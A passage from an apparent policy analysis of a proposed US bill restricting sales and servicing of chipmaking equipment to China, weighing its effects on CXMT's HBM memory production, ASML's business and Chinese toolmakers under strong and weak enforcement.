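Allied governments could comply by changing their own rules, or their companies could obey American ones. Even if the Dutch government objected, ASML might have to stop selling to China, because many of its scanners use light sources from Cymer, its American subsidiary. Washington could also threaten ASML with fines or cut it off from American technology.

If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, the restrictions would begin after a 240-day delay ending in August 2027, or in October with the full extension. China imported about 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an interview with Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a US think tank. At that rate, China could import about 60 more by August or 74 by October. CXMT would need 44 for its planned growth to 2028,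 so it could come close to that number only by taking most of the country's supply or persuading ASML to deliver faster.

Buying new scanners matters more for how much HBM China can make than for which generation it can reach. Brown says that the NXT:1980i, which China can still buy, is good enough for HBM2E and perhaps some HBM3. CXMT has already gone further than that, so either he underrates the machine or CXMT prints its finest features on newer models it bought before the Dutch restrictions. If it relies on those newer models, its ceiling depends on keeping a fairly small number of irreplaceable scanners in good condition, and restricting servicing would lower the ceiling much more than banning new sales.

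The bill would also cut CXMT off from equipment that attracts less attention than lithography, including Japanese inspection machines and Advantest's HBM testers. CXMT could keep using the testers it has, but it might need new ones for HBM4, which has twice as many data pins. Without them, it could test more slowly or in several passes, but might miss faults that appear only at full speed.

CXMT could probably still make HBM4 samples, since a few accurate scanners and hand-picked dies would be enough. Volume production is much less certain, because CXMT has struggled to raise its yields even with foreign help and would have to raise them with ageing machines, fewer outside engineers and less new inspection equipment. HBM3E production would be safer because CXMT has already started it and needs no major new process.

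#### The bill passes and enforcement is weak

The servicing restrictions would be the easiest part of the bill to enforce loosely. The Commerce Department could approve applications one by one, and officials would struggle to tell whether a local engineer was still using ASML's knowledge. ChinaTalk expects the administration to do little beyond the minimum. Parts could also reach China through companies the bill doesn't cover.

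New scanners would be harder to obtain secretly, because each costs $60 million to $80 million, comes from one of only two companies and needs specialists to install it. If enforcement were weak, existing lines would therefore keep running, but expansion might still slow. If officials also granted licences for scanners, China's HBM output would be much the same as if the bill had failed.

### Would a ban speed up Chinese toolmaking?

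ASML and the Dutch government have an interest in keeping the Chinese market, but their main technical argument is sound. A ban would guarantee Chinese toolmakers the customers who now prefer ASML's scanners, and it would give the toolmakers much more experience in working factories. Zhang reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up the development of competing machines.

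ASML would also lose money that helps it stay ahead. China provided 19% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. IO+ estimates that ASML could lose $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year in service revenue, and puts its total Chinese sales at up to $9 billion. A lithography engineer who writes as Lithos Graphein told The Economist that ASML's machines would probably pass to Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the scanners apart and study their data.

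John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, replies that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push ASML out anyway. China's existing subsidies, local purchasing rules and EUV project support his argument. A ban would add to this effort, mostly by changing what Chinese chipmakers choose to buy.

The bill would also make the effort harder, because both the April and June texts cover Chinese toolmakers, which would lose access to many foreign components. More customers would help Aishengna only if it could still get the Japanese parts it needs to build its scanners.

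The Dutch argument is stronger for etching and deposition, where Chinese tools are already close to good enough. If Tokyo Electron had to leave CXMT's plants, AMEC and Naura could take over much of its business there within a few years. The bill might lower CXMT's yield at first but later leave it less dependent on foreign suppliers of these tools.

In lithography, the delay would probably last longer. Even if a ban led China to produce an equivalent of the NXT:1980i in 2032 instead of 2034, the middle of the forecast range, CXMT would still go about five years without a good source of new scanners. After that, China could expand production without Dutch permission, and the ban would have little effect on its output. The June text would expire at the end of 2031, although the Commerce Department could keep the restrictions under its existing powers.
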